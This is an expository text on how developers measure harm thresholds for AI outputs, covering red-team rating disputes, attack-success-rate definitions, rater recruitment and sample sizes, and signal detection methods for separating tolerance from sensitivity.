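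Weidinger and colleagues sent large disagreements between raters to an arbitrator instead of settling them by majority vote. Two raters judged each dialogue on a four-point scale, from "definitely broke the rule" to "definitely didn't", and explained their ratings. If the ratings were at least two points apart, the arbitrator read both explanations and gave a separate rating. Where the rule required raters from the targeted group, the arbitrator also belonged to that group. Arbitrators usually found some merit in both explanations, and they often traced the dispute to an unclear term, such as whether a fictional story that contains a stereotype "promotes" it. A developer can fix that kind of disagreement by rewriting the rule.

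However, two raters could reach opposite verdicts under this procedure without an arbitrator seeing the dialogue, because "probably broke" and "probably didn't break" are only one point apart. A developer who needs a single verdict for each output should use an arbitrator whenever the verdicts conflict.

In the Singapore exercise, different annotators judged the English and regional-language flags, which makes the main comparison hard to interpret. The experts flagged outputs they considered biased, and annotators accepted 49.2% of 829 flags in English and 67.2% of 1,380 flags in regional languages such as Thai, Hindi and Korean. IMDA takes this as a sign that safeguards may be weaker outside English, but warns that the testers' language skills and other factors could have affected the result. Staff affiliated with the agency scored the English flags, while each country had its own annotator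 for the regional language, so the gap could come from the models, the testers or the annotators.

These figures measure how often annotators agreed with a red teamer's flag and leave out replies that nobody flagged, so they aren't failure rates in the ordinary sense either. Red teamers also earned points for every accepted flag, which gave them a reason to submit doubtful ones. In one borderline case, the model suggested cities in Bihar to a man from that Indian state who was looking for a partner. A red teamer flagged this as regional bias, but IMDA points out that many Indians do look for a partner from their own region. Annotators had to choose between "harmful" and "not harmful", and some would have preferred a sliding scale for such cases.

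### When the targets of a stereotype provoke it themselves

The last two rows of the STAR table compare people's success at provoking failures. Members of the targeted group did slightly better on one measure and slightly worse on the other, and neither difference was statistically significant. This evidence gives a developer more reason to recruit members of targeted groups to judge test cases than to provoke failures. But everyone in STAR was told whom to target, and stereotypes about race and gender are widely known in the United States. Outsiders might be worse at provoking failures that involve a prejudice they have never encountered.

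South Koreans who attended universities outside the Seoul area often face the stereotype that they are less able. Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, recruited 20 of them. Each spent about 45 minutes trying to get a chatbot to express the stereotype and judged its replies. They made 82 attempts and counted 52 as successes, 16 as failures and 14 as too ambiguous to judge.

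Participants drew on their own experiences of discrimination, and some believed that outsiders could not have asked such searching questions. The study included no outsiders for comparison, so it can't confirm this. The participants consistently rated a reply as harmful if it treated discrimination as a fact of life and advised people to overcome it by their own efforts. Someone who had never faced the prejudice might find that advice sensible.

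The work also had negative psychological effects. The researchers gave participants the same questionnaires before and after the task and measured each change with Cohen's *d*, here the average change divided by the spread of individual changes. A value of 0.8 or more usually counts as large. Distress rose by 1.1 and negative mood by 1.0. Participants also became more conscious of the stigma attached to their group (0.7). Their regard for the group, called collective self-esteem, fell by 0.5, but that result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049) and would not be significant after correcting for the number of measures. Their personal self-esteem did not change significantly. Five of the 20 participants reacted strongly enough that the researchers recommended follow-up support.

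Yet 14 participants said the session was too short, and most viewed it positively and were willing to take part again. They described pride in their skill, a sense of protecting others like themselves, and a more critical attitude toward AI. Kim and colleagues had no control group and did no follow-up, so they can't show how much of the distress came from seeing attacks on one's own group rather than from offensive material in general, or how long the distress lasted. Anthropic's crowdworkers mostly enjoyed their task, but they could choose subjects that didn't upset them.

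Several participants distrusted their own discomfort and made themselves classify hurtful statistical arguments as safe. Others began to accept the chatbot's insults as what society secretly thinks. Either reaction could make a person flag fewer outputs. But someone who has worked for half an hour to provoke a harmful reply also has a reason to call the result harmful. A developer therefore shouldn't base a harm threshold on people's ratings of outputs they have just provoked.

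It would be better if members of a targeted group helped choose the topics and judge the results, and provoked outputs only if they wanted to. Kim and colleagues kept the task short, paid participants in full even if they stopped early, monitored them for distress, and offered counseling. They did not test which of these safeguards helped. They also excluded seven applicants who showed signs of trauma, a reasonable precaution that may have removed some of the people with the lowest harm thresholds.

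### Failure rates without a stated definition

In published research, the red team often doesn't judge the outputs. Most studies report an *attack success rate*, the share of attempts that an evaluator, usually software rather than a person, counts as having produced harm. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, reviewed 76 papers on red teaming and found that only five developed their own definition of harm and 23 gave none. Most of the others took a definition from earlier work or left it to the model that judged the outputs. Only 13 papers used human annotators. In most of these papers, then, the harm threshold came from an existing dataset, classifier or set of instructions, and reflected how much harm its creators would tolerate.

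Wan and colleagues applied eight automated evaluators to the same 1,040 replies, half from each of two small Meta models. One evaluator counted any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a failure, and three were classifiers. The other four were GPT-4o with different instructions, and the wording of those instructions can change the verdicts. Failure rates ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. Both extremes came from the same 520 Llama 3 replies, in which one evaluator found 10 failures and another found 40.

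The choice of evaluator could reverse a comparison between the models. The HarmBench classifier, a widely used research tool, put the failure rate at 4.4% for the older Llama 2 and 1.9% for Llama 3. OpenAI's moderation tool put it at 3.5% for Llama 2 and 7.7% for Llama 3. After a correction for multiple comparisons, only the difference found with OpenAI's tool was statistically significant. A human reader found almost no difference between the models (4.2% and 5.0%).

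The cutoff had a large effect too. One of the GPT-4o judges scored each reply from 1 to 5. The failure rate was 4.6% if a score of 3 or more counted as a failure, but 1.3% if only a 5 did. Researchers have used the 5-only cutoff in published work. A reader who saw only the two percentages might think a developer had made its model much safer, although the replies and scores were identical.

Some of the disagreement was error, which developers shouldn't mistake for a difference in tolerance. OpenAI's tool flagged 34 Llama 3 replies that the human reader passed, and 32 of them were refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or other weapons. The tool checked only the reply and apparently flagged these refusals for the dangerous words in them. It also has no category for misinformation, which caused most of its misses.

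All eight evaluators agreed on 928 of the 1,040 replies (89%), but most of those replies were obviously harmless. They disagreed on 39 of the 48 replies that the human reader had labeled as failures. Their disagreements mattered less when the difference being measured was large. In a comparison of two ways of attacking the models, all eight found that the same one produced more failures, by margins of 58 to 91 percentage points.

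The only human reader was the paper's first author. For dangerous subjects such as weapons, the author counted a reply as a failure if it agreed to help and offered steps, even if the steps wouldn't work. For less severe subjects such as fake news, a reply failed only if it could cause harm, so an obvious joke passed. These rules are sensible, but other people might draw the line elsewhere. The author also found it hard to judge some claims about unfamiliar countries. Wan and colleagues therefore call the labels a reference point and not the truth. The evaluator that best matched the labels is the one whose judgment is closest to this author's, which is little evidence of how well it would match the public's.

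### What to record about a red team

A developer should describe the people who provoked the outputs separately from the people who judged them. Each description should include the group shares needed to audit a rater pool, calculated by attempts or ratings as well as by people. In Anthropic's exercise, 50 of the 324 workers made most of the attempts, and readers would learn little about those 50 from a breakdown of all 324. The developer could report attempts by group without naming anyone by using a private code to link survey answers to attempts.

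The record also needs to show who was missing. STAR reports that it could not recruit as many nonbinary people, Asian men and Hispanic men as planned. The record should include applicants the developer screened out and participants who quit, along with any reasons for quitting that those participants are willing to give.

To show what the red team covered, the developer should state who chose the topics, what instructions and keyword lists the team received, which languages it used, and what it was paid or rewarded for. A count of attempts by topic and targeted group would let readers see what the team barely tested. Without that count, they can't tell whether a low number of failures means that the model is safe or that the team made few or no attempts.

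The most important thing to report about the judgments is the exact definition of a failure. Wan and colleagues recommend stating whether complying with a harmful request is enough or the output must also be capable of causing harm. They also recommend reporting the cutoff, the judges' relevant expertise, and the version and instructions of any model judge, and checking that judge against a small set of human labels. The developer should also report how it resolved disagreements and whether the judges had provoked any of the outputs themselves. It should keep every individual rating with its explanation, so that someone with a different target population or cutoff can recalculate the failure rate without exposing more people to the material.

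## Recruiting raters: which groups, how many people, how many items

Once a developer has a target population and a set of items, it has to recruit raters. How it recruits them determines whether their ratings can represent the population at all, and the numbers of raters and items determine how precise the estimates are.

### Four ways to find raters

In a *probability sample*, every member of the population has a known chance of selection, usually because researchers draw names or addresses at random from a nearly complete list. Statisticians can then calculate how far the sample's result is likely to be from the whole population's. Probability samples are the best basis for a population-level limit, but they are the most expensive and still miss people who refuse to take part.

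Some researchers reuse large surveys to avoid the cost of recruiting raters. *PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) draws on the Integrated Values Survey, whose trained interviewers questioned 156,658 people face to face, in nationally representative samples from 92 countries. The researchers took 100 respondents from each of 20 countries and had language models turn their survey answers into about 500,000 pairs of preferred and rejected chatbot replies. The data draw on a much broader range of people than most pools of paid raters do, but the 2,000 respondents never saw the replies. A developer can use such data to steer a model toward a country's values, but can't derive a harm threshold from them.

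A *quota sample* has a fixed number of places for each group, and the developer fills them with people who have already joined an online panel. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries through Prolific, a marketplace for paid research participants. Participants talked with 21 language models and rated the replies. For the United Kingdom and the United States, the researchers used samples of at least 300 people, matched to the census on age, ethnicity and gender. Elsewhere they ran 33 separate national studies so that people from countries with many Prolific workers wouldn't take most of the places. Participants earned £9 an hour for about 70 minutes, or roughly £16,000 in total.

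PRISM was unusually broad for its time, but it shows that a pool recruited with quotas can still be skewed. All participants spoke English, and 84% had already used a language model. More than 65% were White, and the two countries with census-matched samples supplied over 40% of the pool. Even those samples differed somewhat from recent census data.

A larger project at Meta covered fewer countries in more depth. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) drew on 15,000 people recruited by the polling company YouGov in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. YouGov matched each national sample on age, gender, education and region, and the US sample on race too. Participants could read the material in a main language of their country. With about 3,000 people per country on average, researchers can study groups within a country, which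 PRISM's smaller national samples rarely allow.

Panels can also have too few participants in some countries. Agarwal and colleagues wanted human evaluators in five countries, but Prolific had too few participants in Malaysia and Zimbabwe. They recruited 176 people in the other three. Because that was too few to represent those countries, they asked participants which reply was more typical of their country's values. That question measures what people believe about others in their country, which may differ from what they would tolerate themselves.

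A *convenience crowd* consists of whoever responds. *Alignment Debt* (2025) recruited AI users in four African countries through social media advertisements and through university, professional and technology networks. It dropped Ghana and Senegal because they yielded only 12 and 54 usable participants, which left 282 people in Kenya and 129 in Nigeria. A convenience crowd is a cheap way to test instructions or discover unexpected objections. It can't show what percentage of a country objects, because nobody knows how the people who answered differ from everyone else.

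The fourth approach is to *oversample* small groups, recruiting more of their members than their share of the population would supply. Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) did this in *Whose View of Safety?* for DIVE, a dataset of ratings of AI-generated images. They combined two genders, three age bands and five ethnic groups into 30 groups and recruited 23 to 25 people for each. Each person received $22.50 for rating about 50 images, so total pay was around $16,000. This design is good for comparing groups, but the pool's overall average doesn't represent any real population unless researchers weight the groups by their population shares.

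### People who won't read harmful material

Whatever the design, a developer can't make people read threats or look at violent images, so those with the least tolerance for such material may be missing from the ratings. Rastogi and colleagues accepted only people who had opted in to harmful content, and hid each image until the rater chose to view or skip it. These protections are reasonable, but they also let the most sensitive people decline to take part or skip images.

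The resulting error equals the share of people who decline multiplied by the difference between their flag rate and that of the people who agree. Suppose 40% of adults decline and would have flagged 60% of the items, while those who agree flag 40%. The rate for the whole population is 48%, so the pool's rate is eight points too low. Recruiting more people who are willing to rate would not reduce this error. Quotas for age and gender don't help if willing and unwilling people differ within each group.

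The wording of the invitation can reduce one kind of self-selection. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026) recruited 960 Americans with a message about "perceptions of and experiences with GenAI tools." The message left out failures and harms so that people with bad experiences would not be especially likely to sign up. A developer that plans to show disturbing material still has to warn people before they see it, but it could ask everyone to rate a few mild items before the warning and then record who leaves. If those who leave rated the mild items more strictly than those who stay, the remaining pool is probably too lenient.

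### Which groups need their own quota

A *stratum* is a subgroup that a developer recruits or weights separately, such as an age band within a country. A trait is most useful for defining strata if people who differ in it also rate differently. When DIVE's raters judged how harmful they personally found an image, the probability that a Black rater would give a higher score than a White rater was 0.57, where 0.5 would mean no difference. The probability was 0.55 for women compared with men and only 0.503 for Generation Z compared with Generation X. A developer who could use only two traits for this material would choose ethnicity and gender. Age seemed to matter more for the lynching-tree conversation, so a small pilot on the developer's own items is a better guide than another project's results.

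Even useful demographic traits explain little about how any individual rates. In the datasets where demographics improved Saakyan and colleagues' statistical models, adding them reduced the unexplained variation between raters by about 5% on average. Most disagreement is therefore between people in the same stratum, so two or three members can't represent it.

That makes it expensive to combine many traits. With 25 people per group, DIVE's 30 groups need 750 people. Saakyan and colleagues recommend also recruiting by cultural background, which they divide into four categories. This would raise the totals to 120 groups and 3,000 people, and adding three levels of education would raise them to 360 groups and 9,000 people.

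A sample that follows population shares would leave many of these groups empty. A group that makes up 0.5% of the population is missing from 61% of random samples of 100 people and has an average of five members in a sample of 1,000. Agarwal and colleagues combined sex, four age bands and three levels of education, which divides 100 people per country into 24 groups of about four. That is enough to reproduce the national mix but far too few to describe any one group.

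A cheaper plan is to set separate quotas for traits such as age, gender and ethnicity, and to combine two traits only where there is reason to expect the combination to matter.

### How many people per group

If *n* randomly chosen people rate an item and a share *p* of them flag it, the 95% margin of error is approximately

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*).

The margin is widest at a flag rate of 50%, exactly where the verdict is most in doubt.

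| Raters in the group | Margin of error at a 50% flag rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | ±31 points |
| 25 | ±20 points |
| 50 | ±14 points |
| 100 | ±10 points |
| 385 | ±5 points |
| 1,068 | ±3 points |

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many raters. If half of 25 raters object to an item, the true share of their group that objects could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to 70%, so the developer can't tell whether most of the group objects. At DIVE's rate of pay, having four groups of 25 rate 50 items would cost $2,250, and using four groups of 385 would cost nearly $35,000.

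The formula is unreliable near 0% and 100%. If none of 25 raters flags an item, it gives a margin of error of zero, although as many as 11% of the population might object. It also accounts only for random sampling error, so a developer who applies it to a panel of volunteers has to warn that self-selection could make the real error larger.

Comparing two groups is harder, because both figures are uncertain. With 23 Black and 25 White raters on the lynching-tree conversation, the margin on the gap is

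1.96 × √(0.70 × 0.30 / 23 + 0.36 × 0.64 / 25) ≈ 27 points,

so the 34-point gap has an interval of roughly 7 to 60 points. The gap is probably real, but it could be modest or enormous. Reducing the margin to 10 points would take about 170 people in each group. Smaller gaps require much larger groups. For a nine-point gap, like the one on hate speech in STAR, a developer would need about 480 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting it on a single item.

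Kirk and colleagues tested how a panel's size and makeup affect which language model it chooses. They repeatedly drew panels of 10, 20, 50 or 100 people from a census-matched sample, let each panel choose its favorite model, and checked how the whole sample had rated that model. Smaller panels were more likely to choose a model that people in general liked less. Panels of 100 White Americans chose models that suited the overall population at least as well as those chosen by representative panels, but that suited non-White participants worse. A developer who checked only the average rating would have missed this. The participants rated replies overall rather than for harmfulness, but a panel that sets a harm threshold could fail a minority in the same way.

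### More ratings from the same people

A developer might try to save money by asking 25 people to rate hundreds of items each. That produces a lot of ratings, but a strict rater tends to be strict on one item after another, so each new rating from that person adds less information about the population. If each person gives *m* ratings and the correlation between one person's ratings is *ρ*, the information in the whole set is equivalent to

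total ratings / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

ratings from unrelated people. Take 2,500 ratings and a correlation of 0.1. If 25 people give 100 ratings each, the set is worth about 229 independent ratings. If 100 people give 25 each, it is worth about 735, and if 500 people give five each, about 1,786. The 25 people could go on rating forever and never get past 250.

Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, estimated the effect with real ratings. They simulated two models, one that answered as the human raters did and another that did so with random errors in 30% of its answers, and counted how many ratings an evaluation needed to reliably identify the worse model. For a set of social media comments, 500 ratings seemed enough if the analysis ignored who had given them. The real raters had worked through the comments in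 batches of 20. When the simulation kept each batch with its own raters, the number needed rose to 2,500 on several measures and to 1,000 on others. Analysts who ignore who gave each rating will therefore overestimate the strength of their evidence. To avoid this, a developer needs a lasting private code for each rater, which many public datasets lack.

Repeated ratings are useful for measuring how consistent people are. In *The Reasonable Effectiveness of Diverse Evaluation Data* (Aroyo, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2023), 19 raters judged some of the same conversations again after four months. Eleven of them contradicted their earlier answers at least ten times, and one did so 3,199 times.

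### More items or more raters per item

A study with 1,000 ratings to allocate could collect one rating on each of 1,000 items or 100 ratings on each of ten. *Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026), a summary of work at Google Research, reports that the usual one to five raters per item are often too few and that reliable results often require more than ten.

The evidence comes from simulations by Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) in *Forest vs Tree*. They generated answers from two models, one deliberately worse, and from simulated raters who disagreed about as often as the people in several real datasets. They tried totals from 100 to 50,000 ratings, with up to 500 raters per item, to find the fewest ratings needed to detect the worse model.

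The best split depended on how they scored the models. *Accuracy* compares a model's most common answer with the raters' most common answer. *Total variation* compares the full spread of answers, so it distinguishes an item that 55% of people flag from one that 95% flag.

| Source of ratings | Smallest budget for accuracy | Smallest budget for total variation |
|---|---|---|
| Social media comments | 2,500 ratings, 1 per item | 1,000 ratings, 120 per item |
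| DICES | 1,000 ratings, 1 per item | 500 ratings, 80 per item |
| D3 | 2,500 ratings, 2 per item | 1,000 ratings, 140 per item |

A developer who wants to know how many people object to an item needs the spread of answers, so the right-hand column is the relevant one, but the developer shouldn't copy those numbers. In DICES, 500 ratings at 80 per item cover only about six conversations. Six were enough because the simulation spread the worse model's errors over every item. A real model might fail only on questions about self-harm, and six conversations could easily include none of those. The preferred number of raters per item also depends on the statistical test. For total variation on DICES, seven raters per item gave the narrowest confidence interval at the same budget. These simulations also treated every rating as independent, which later work on repeated raters shows is too optimistic.

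Training a model differs from testing one because errors in individual labels can average out over many examples. In *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026), models learned to predict the spread of raters' answers on 990 DICES conversations, and three raters per item gave 90% of the possible improvement on one measure of fit. Raters chose only between safe and unsafe, and more complicated scales may need more raters.

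Many existing datasets have many raters overall but few per item. For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (2025), researchers paid 1,095 people about $6,000 in total to rate five replies each, which gave about three ratings for each of the 1,762 replies. D3's pool is far larger, but *GRASP* (2023) reports about 24 ratings per item, with at least three from each region. Such datasets can show that one group is stricter on average, but not what share of a group objects to a particular item, which would take 25 or more raters from that group.

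### Spending the budget on close calls

Few developers can afford that many raters for every item, and most items don't need them. Extra raters improve accuracy much more on items that divide people than on items most people agree about. If 90% of a population would flag an item, the majority of a three-person panel will match the population's majority view 97% of the time. If 55% would flag it, a three-person panel will match that view only 57% of the time, a 25-person panel 69%, and a 385-person panel about 98%.

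Raters often split almost evenly on material that people wrote to provoke a chatbot. In the experiment by Aroyo, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 40 people rated each of 990 conversations, and about a quarter of the conversations received nearly equal numbers of "safe" and "unsafe" ratings. A small panel can miss such a split, because three raters will all agree on an evenly divided item a quarter of the time, as will five raters about 6% of the time.

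A developer can therefore have five people rate every item, then send the items that divide them to a much larger panel. Which items need more raters depends on the aggregation rule. If the developer blocks anything that at least 20% of people flag, an item that half the population flags is clearly over the limit, and the extra raters should go to items near 20%.

Rastogi and colleagues chose DIVE's images largely because six earlier judgments of each had been split, so DIVE's raters probably disagreed more than they would have on a random set of images. To estimate how often people disagree in ordinary use, a developer has to give the large panel some randomly chosen items too. The first round also needs varied raters, because if five similar people all pass an item that would offend another group, it never reaches the second round.

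The items may also be too similar for raters to disagree about them. Zhang and colleagues found that when they drew four replies from a language model in the usual way, only 15% of the sets included one that favored traditional values. When they asked the model for four replies representing diverse values, the figure rose to 60%. A developer that tests only a model's usual replies could mistake a lack of variety in those replies for agreement among its raters.

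### Letting a model find the contested items

Saakyan and colleagues divided countries into four quarters of the Inglehart–Welzel map and called an item culturally sensitive if a majority in exactly one quarter would probably flag it as unsafe. One comment in D3 expressed disgust at the Roman Catholic Church. None of the eight raters from secular countries that emphasize self-expression found the comment offensive, but all five from traditional countries with the same emphasis did.

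About 10% to 14% of the items in the four largest usable datasets met this definition. The estimate is rough because as few as three raters could represent a quarter of the map, and on most scales any rating above the lowest counted as unsafe. Under a stricter standard of certainty, the overall share fell to about 3%. Even so, a pool that left out one quarter of the map could miss a noticeable number of items that people in that quarter consider harmful.

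The researchers then tested whether a language model could find these items, so that a developer could send them to a broad panel. They trained Gemma 3, a small Google model, to separate culturally sensitive items in D3 from items that every quarter considered safe. Its F1 score was 0.72. F1 combines the share of sensitive items that the model finds with the share of flagged items that are actually sensitive, and a perfect score is 1. But half the test items were sensitive, so flagging every item would have scored about 0.67. The model's advantage was small, though statistically significant.

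In practice, sensitive items are much rarer than in that test. Suppose 110 out of 1,000 items are sensitive, and the model finds 72% of them but also wrongly picks 28% of the rest. It would pick about 330 items, including 79 sensitive ones. A random selection of 330 would include about 36. The developer would get roughly twice as many sensitive items for the same money, but would still miss 31 of the 110.

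The model also needs training examples that a broad pool has already rated, so it can't replace the first round of recruitment. A developer who uses such a model should have the broad panel rate a random sample of the items it did not select. Otherwise nobody will know how many contested items the model missed, or who objected to them.

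## Measuring a threshold separately from the ability to recognize harm

If a group of raters flagged few items, its members may tolerate a great deal, or they may have failed to recognize harm that they would have objected to. A population-level limit should reflect their tolerance but not their mistakes. Psychophysics, the measurement of perception, has methods for separating the two. Psychologists developed these methods for sensations such as pain and brightness, and the methods need some adjustment before they work for harm.

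### Finding the 50% point

In a typical pain experiment, a researcher gives someone electric shocks of several strengths, many times each and in random order, and asks after each shock whether it hurt. Weak shocks almost never get a "yes" and strong ones almost always do. In between, the same shock hurts on some trials and not on others. Plotting the share of "yes" answers against the strength of the shock gives an S-shaped *psychometric curve*, and researchers usually take the strength that gets 50% "yes" answers as the threshold. A common formula for the curve is

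P(yes) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*x* − *T*)/*s*)),

where *x* is the strength, *T* is the threshold and *s* sets how gradually the curve rises. Suppose two people both have a threshold of 5. If *s* is 0.5 for one of them, that person says "yes" to a shock of strength 6 on 88% of trials. If *s* is 2 for the other, the figure is 62%. They have the same threshold, but one is much more consistent.

A *staircase* finds the threshold with fewer shocks. The researcher weakens the shock after every "yes" and strengthens it after every "no", so the strength settles around the level where both answers are equally likely. *Horizontal Body Position Reduces Cortical Pain-Related Processing*, an experiment with students who lay flat or sat up, used this method with shocks to the forearm. The researchers note that people get used to pain over a long series of stimuli. Raters who read hundreds of insults in a row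 might also get used to them, which would raise their thresholds during the work.

*Signal Detection Theory*, a set of university lecture slides, lists two influences on when a person says "yes": their real threshold and their criterion for reporting. For example, someone can feel pain and decide not to mention it. Measuring the 50% point precisely therefore doesn't explain why the person starts saying "yes" there.

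### Two groups that catch the same share of harmful items

In signal detection theory, each item gives a rater some amount of evidence of harm. Harmful items usually give more than harmless ones, but the two ranges overlap. The rater says "harmful" when the evidence passes a *criterion*. Sheth, Shalin and Kursuncu (2021), in *Defining and Detecting Toxicity on Social Media*, describe toxic comments in these terms and warn that culture can affect the criterion. They also give examples of raters who lack knowledge, such as a Western reader who may take the word "jihad" as a sign of extremism, although it also appears in harmless religious writing. That reader's mistake comes from being unable to tell the two uses apart, not from being strict.

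To measure both things, a developer needs a set of items already sorted into harmful and harmless. The *hit rate*, *H*, is the share of harmful items that the raters flag, and the *false-alarm rate*, *F*, is the share of harmless items that they flag. The formulas for sensitivity and criterion are

d′ = z(*H*) − z(*F*)

c = −½[z(*H*) + z(*F*)],

where z converts a percentage into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. For example, z is 0 at 50%, 0.25 at 60% and −0.25 at 40%. A higher d′ means that the raters tell harmful items from harmless ones more reliably. A higher c means that they need more evidence before they flag anything.

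| | Group one | Group two |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful items flagged (*H*) | 60% | 60% |
| Harmless items flagged (*F*) | 11% | 40% |
| z(*H*) | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| z(*F*) | −1.25 | −0.25 |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Criterion (c) | 0.5 | 0 |

These groups differ, but a developer who looked only at the harmful items would not see it. Group one is tolerant. Its members recognize harm fairly well but flag an item only when the evidence is strong. If they lowered their criterion to 0, they would flag 77% of the harmful items and 23% of the harmless ones. Group two has no leaning toward or against flagging, but its members discriminate poorly. Asking them to flag less readily would be a bad remedy, because if they flagged only 11% of the harmless items, they would catch just 23% of the harmful ones. They need clearer instructions, more context or explanations of unfamiliar terms.

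Group one may not need a remedy. If its members come from the target population, their tolerance is what the developer set out to measure. If the developer had instead hired them to apply a written policy and they were too lenient, it could retrain them.

False alarms matter more when harmful items are rare. If 100 out of 10,000 items are harmful, both groups would flag 60 of the 100, but group one would also flag about 1,050 harmless items and group two about 3,970. Sheth and colleagues note that lowering the criterion on real social media can produce far more false alarms than correct flags.

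### What a criterion implies about costs

Bakalar, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness On The Ground*, describe how a team at Facebook adapted signal detection to people who review posts for bullying. An expert in the company's policy judges a subset of the posts, and the team treats those judgments as correct. From the reviewers' hits and false alarms, it works out how bad they seem to think a missed case of bullying is, compared with a wrongly flagged post. If *p* is the share of posts that really are bullying, that ratio is

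((1 − *p*) / *p*) × e^(−c × d′).

When half the posts are bullying, group one's ratio is 0.47, so its members act as if a missed case were about half as bad as a wrong flag. Group two's ratio is 1. When only 10% of the posts are bullying, the same hit and false-alarm rates give ratios of about 4 and 9, so even group one would seem to treat a missed case as much worse than a wrong flag. A developer therefore can't infer much about what raters value from their criterion without knowing how common harm was in the items the raters saw.

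Bakalar and colleagues use the ratio to check whether reviewers treat posts from different groups of users alike. They argue against comparing error rates alone because easy posts, such as "Happy birthday!", change those rates but are no evidence of bias either way. But their own estimates are calculated from the same error rates, so easy posts can distort them too. If a developer doubled the number of harmless items in the worked example by adding birthday greetings that nobody flags, group two's false-alarm rate would fall from 40% to 20%. Its d′ would rise from 0.5 to 1.1 and its c from 0 to 0.3, even though no one's judgments had changed. Comparisons between groups are safe only if both rate the same items.

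The method also assumes that evidence of harm follows two bell curves of equal width. Bakalar and colleagues note that this assumption would fail for a collection with obviously harmful posts, obviously harmless posts and a third cluster of ambiguous ones. They add that d′ can be low for several reasons. The posts may be hard to judge, or the reviewers may rush because they don't care about mistakes that affect a certain group.

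### Pain thresholds and crooked lines

Clark and Clark (1980) used signal detection to compare Nepalese porters with Western visitors on a Himalayan trek. The porters needed stronger electric shocks than the visitors did before they called them painful. A traditional threshold measurement would have shown only this difference, not whether the porters had duller senses. But the porters told stronger shocks from weaker ones about as well as the visitors did, which indicated similar sensitivity. The researchers therefore attributed the porters' higher criterion for reporting pain to stoicism.

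The result fits earlier work by the same research group. In *Effects of Moderate and High Doses of Marihuana on Thermal Pain*, Clark, Janal and colleagues (1981) applied the method to sixteen habitual marijuana users given heat stimuli. They report that in previous studies ethnicity, age and instructions changed people's criterion for reporting pain but not their ability to discriminate. Because instructions can shift the criterion, a translated questionnaire could by itself create a difference between raters in different countries. The Nepal study also doesn't isolate culture, because the porters carry heavy loads for a living. Cross-cultural pain experiments in general have used such varied groups and methods that no consistent difference in responses has emerged.

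Vision research gives a less tidy example. Segall, Campbell and Herskovits (1966) collected the measurements of the Müller-Lyer illusion that Henrich and colleagues later made famous. They showed people pairs of lines with arrowheads and varied the relative lengths to find the 50% point, the difference at which a person picked each line as the longer one equally often. American undergraduates needed one line to be about a fifth longer before the two seemed equal, while San foragers needed almost no difference.

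Those numbers measure differences in people's answers, which may not reflect differences in what they saw. Amir and Firestone argue that culture doesn't create the illusion, which makes a deep perceptual difference less likely. If they are right, much of the variation must have another source. People may have understood the question differently, or some may have ignored the arrowheads because they thought the task was a test of measurement.

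Signal detection can't settle this dispute. An illusion that makes one line look longer on every trial and a habit of answering "longer" when unsure both shift a person's answers toward "longer", which changes c and leaves d′ the same. Likewise, the porters' equal discrimination rules out a general loss of sensation, but every shock may still have felt slightly milder to them.

For harm, this ambiguity is often acceptable. A person who feels an insult more keenly and a person who is quicker to object will both object at the same point, and a limit that reflects a population's tolerance should count both. The ambiguity matters when people conceal an objection. Some of the South Korean participants who provoked stereotypes about themselves labeled hurtful arguments as safe because they distrusted their own discomfort. Their answers would give a high criterion that doesn't reflect what they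 were willing to tolerate.

### No meter and no answer key

*Towards an Objective Psychophysics of Pain* (1991) points out that nobody can contest a person's report that something hurts, and reports of harm are similar in this respect. Even so, in its experiment with electrical stimuli, two traditional ways of measuring pain gave results similar to those of a signal detection method, which measures how finely people can tell stimuli apart. This was possible because the experimenters controlled the current, so they knew which of two shocks was stronger even though they couldn't check whether a shock was painful.

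A developer has no such instrument for harm. There is no unit for measuring how much worse a threat is than a slur, and no independent record of which items are truly harmful. To calculate hits and false alarms, the developer has to treat someone's judgments as correct, such as those of the company's policy experts or the majority of the raters, and the result depends on whose judgments they are. On the DICES conversations that safety experts rated "unsafe" and the crowd rated "safe", the crowd looks lenient if the experts' ratings are the standard, and the experts look too strict if the crowd's are. The developer can't tell from the ratings alone which description is right.

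Sensitivity has the same problem. Suppose the reference classifies sexual jokes as harmful and mockery of religion as harmless, and one group of raters consistently believes the opposite. The group's d′ would be very low, even though its members might apply their own standard without error. Training them to match the reference would erase a real difference in values.

Two inexpensive checks help distinguish confusion from disagreement. The developer can ask people to rate some items again after a few weeks. Raters who contradict themselves probably find the items hard to judge, while raters who repeat an unusual answer probably mean it. The developer can also ask factual questions about the items, such as what a phrase refers to, because a group's rating of an item it misunderstands isn't useful evidence of how much harm it tolerates.

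### Graded prompts in place of graded shocks

Harm has no unit, but researchers can still write items that get steadily worse. *PLURIHARMS* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to rewrite each of 5,692 risky prompts at eleven levels, from completely benign to unambiguously harmful. A series about locks, for example, might begin with a question about how a lock works and end with a request for help breaking into a particular house. The researchers selected 150 of the 62,612 resulting prompts, mostly from near the middle of the range. A hundred people then rated all 150 from 0 to 100. The instructions gave a question about the weather in Seattle as an example of 0 and a request for help trafficking children as an example of 100.

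The intended levels had a rank correlation of 0.59 with the human ratings, where 1 would mean both put the prompts in the same order. The levels therefore partly match human judgment, but a level set by a language model is much less exact than a physical measurement such as voltage. Two prompts at level 0.6 can differ a lot in how bad people find them, especially if they concern different subjects.

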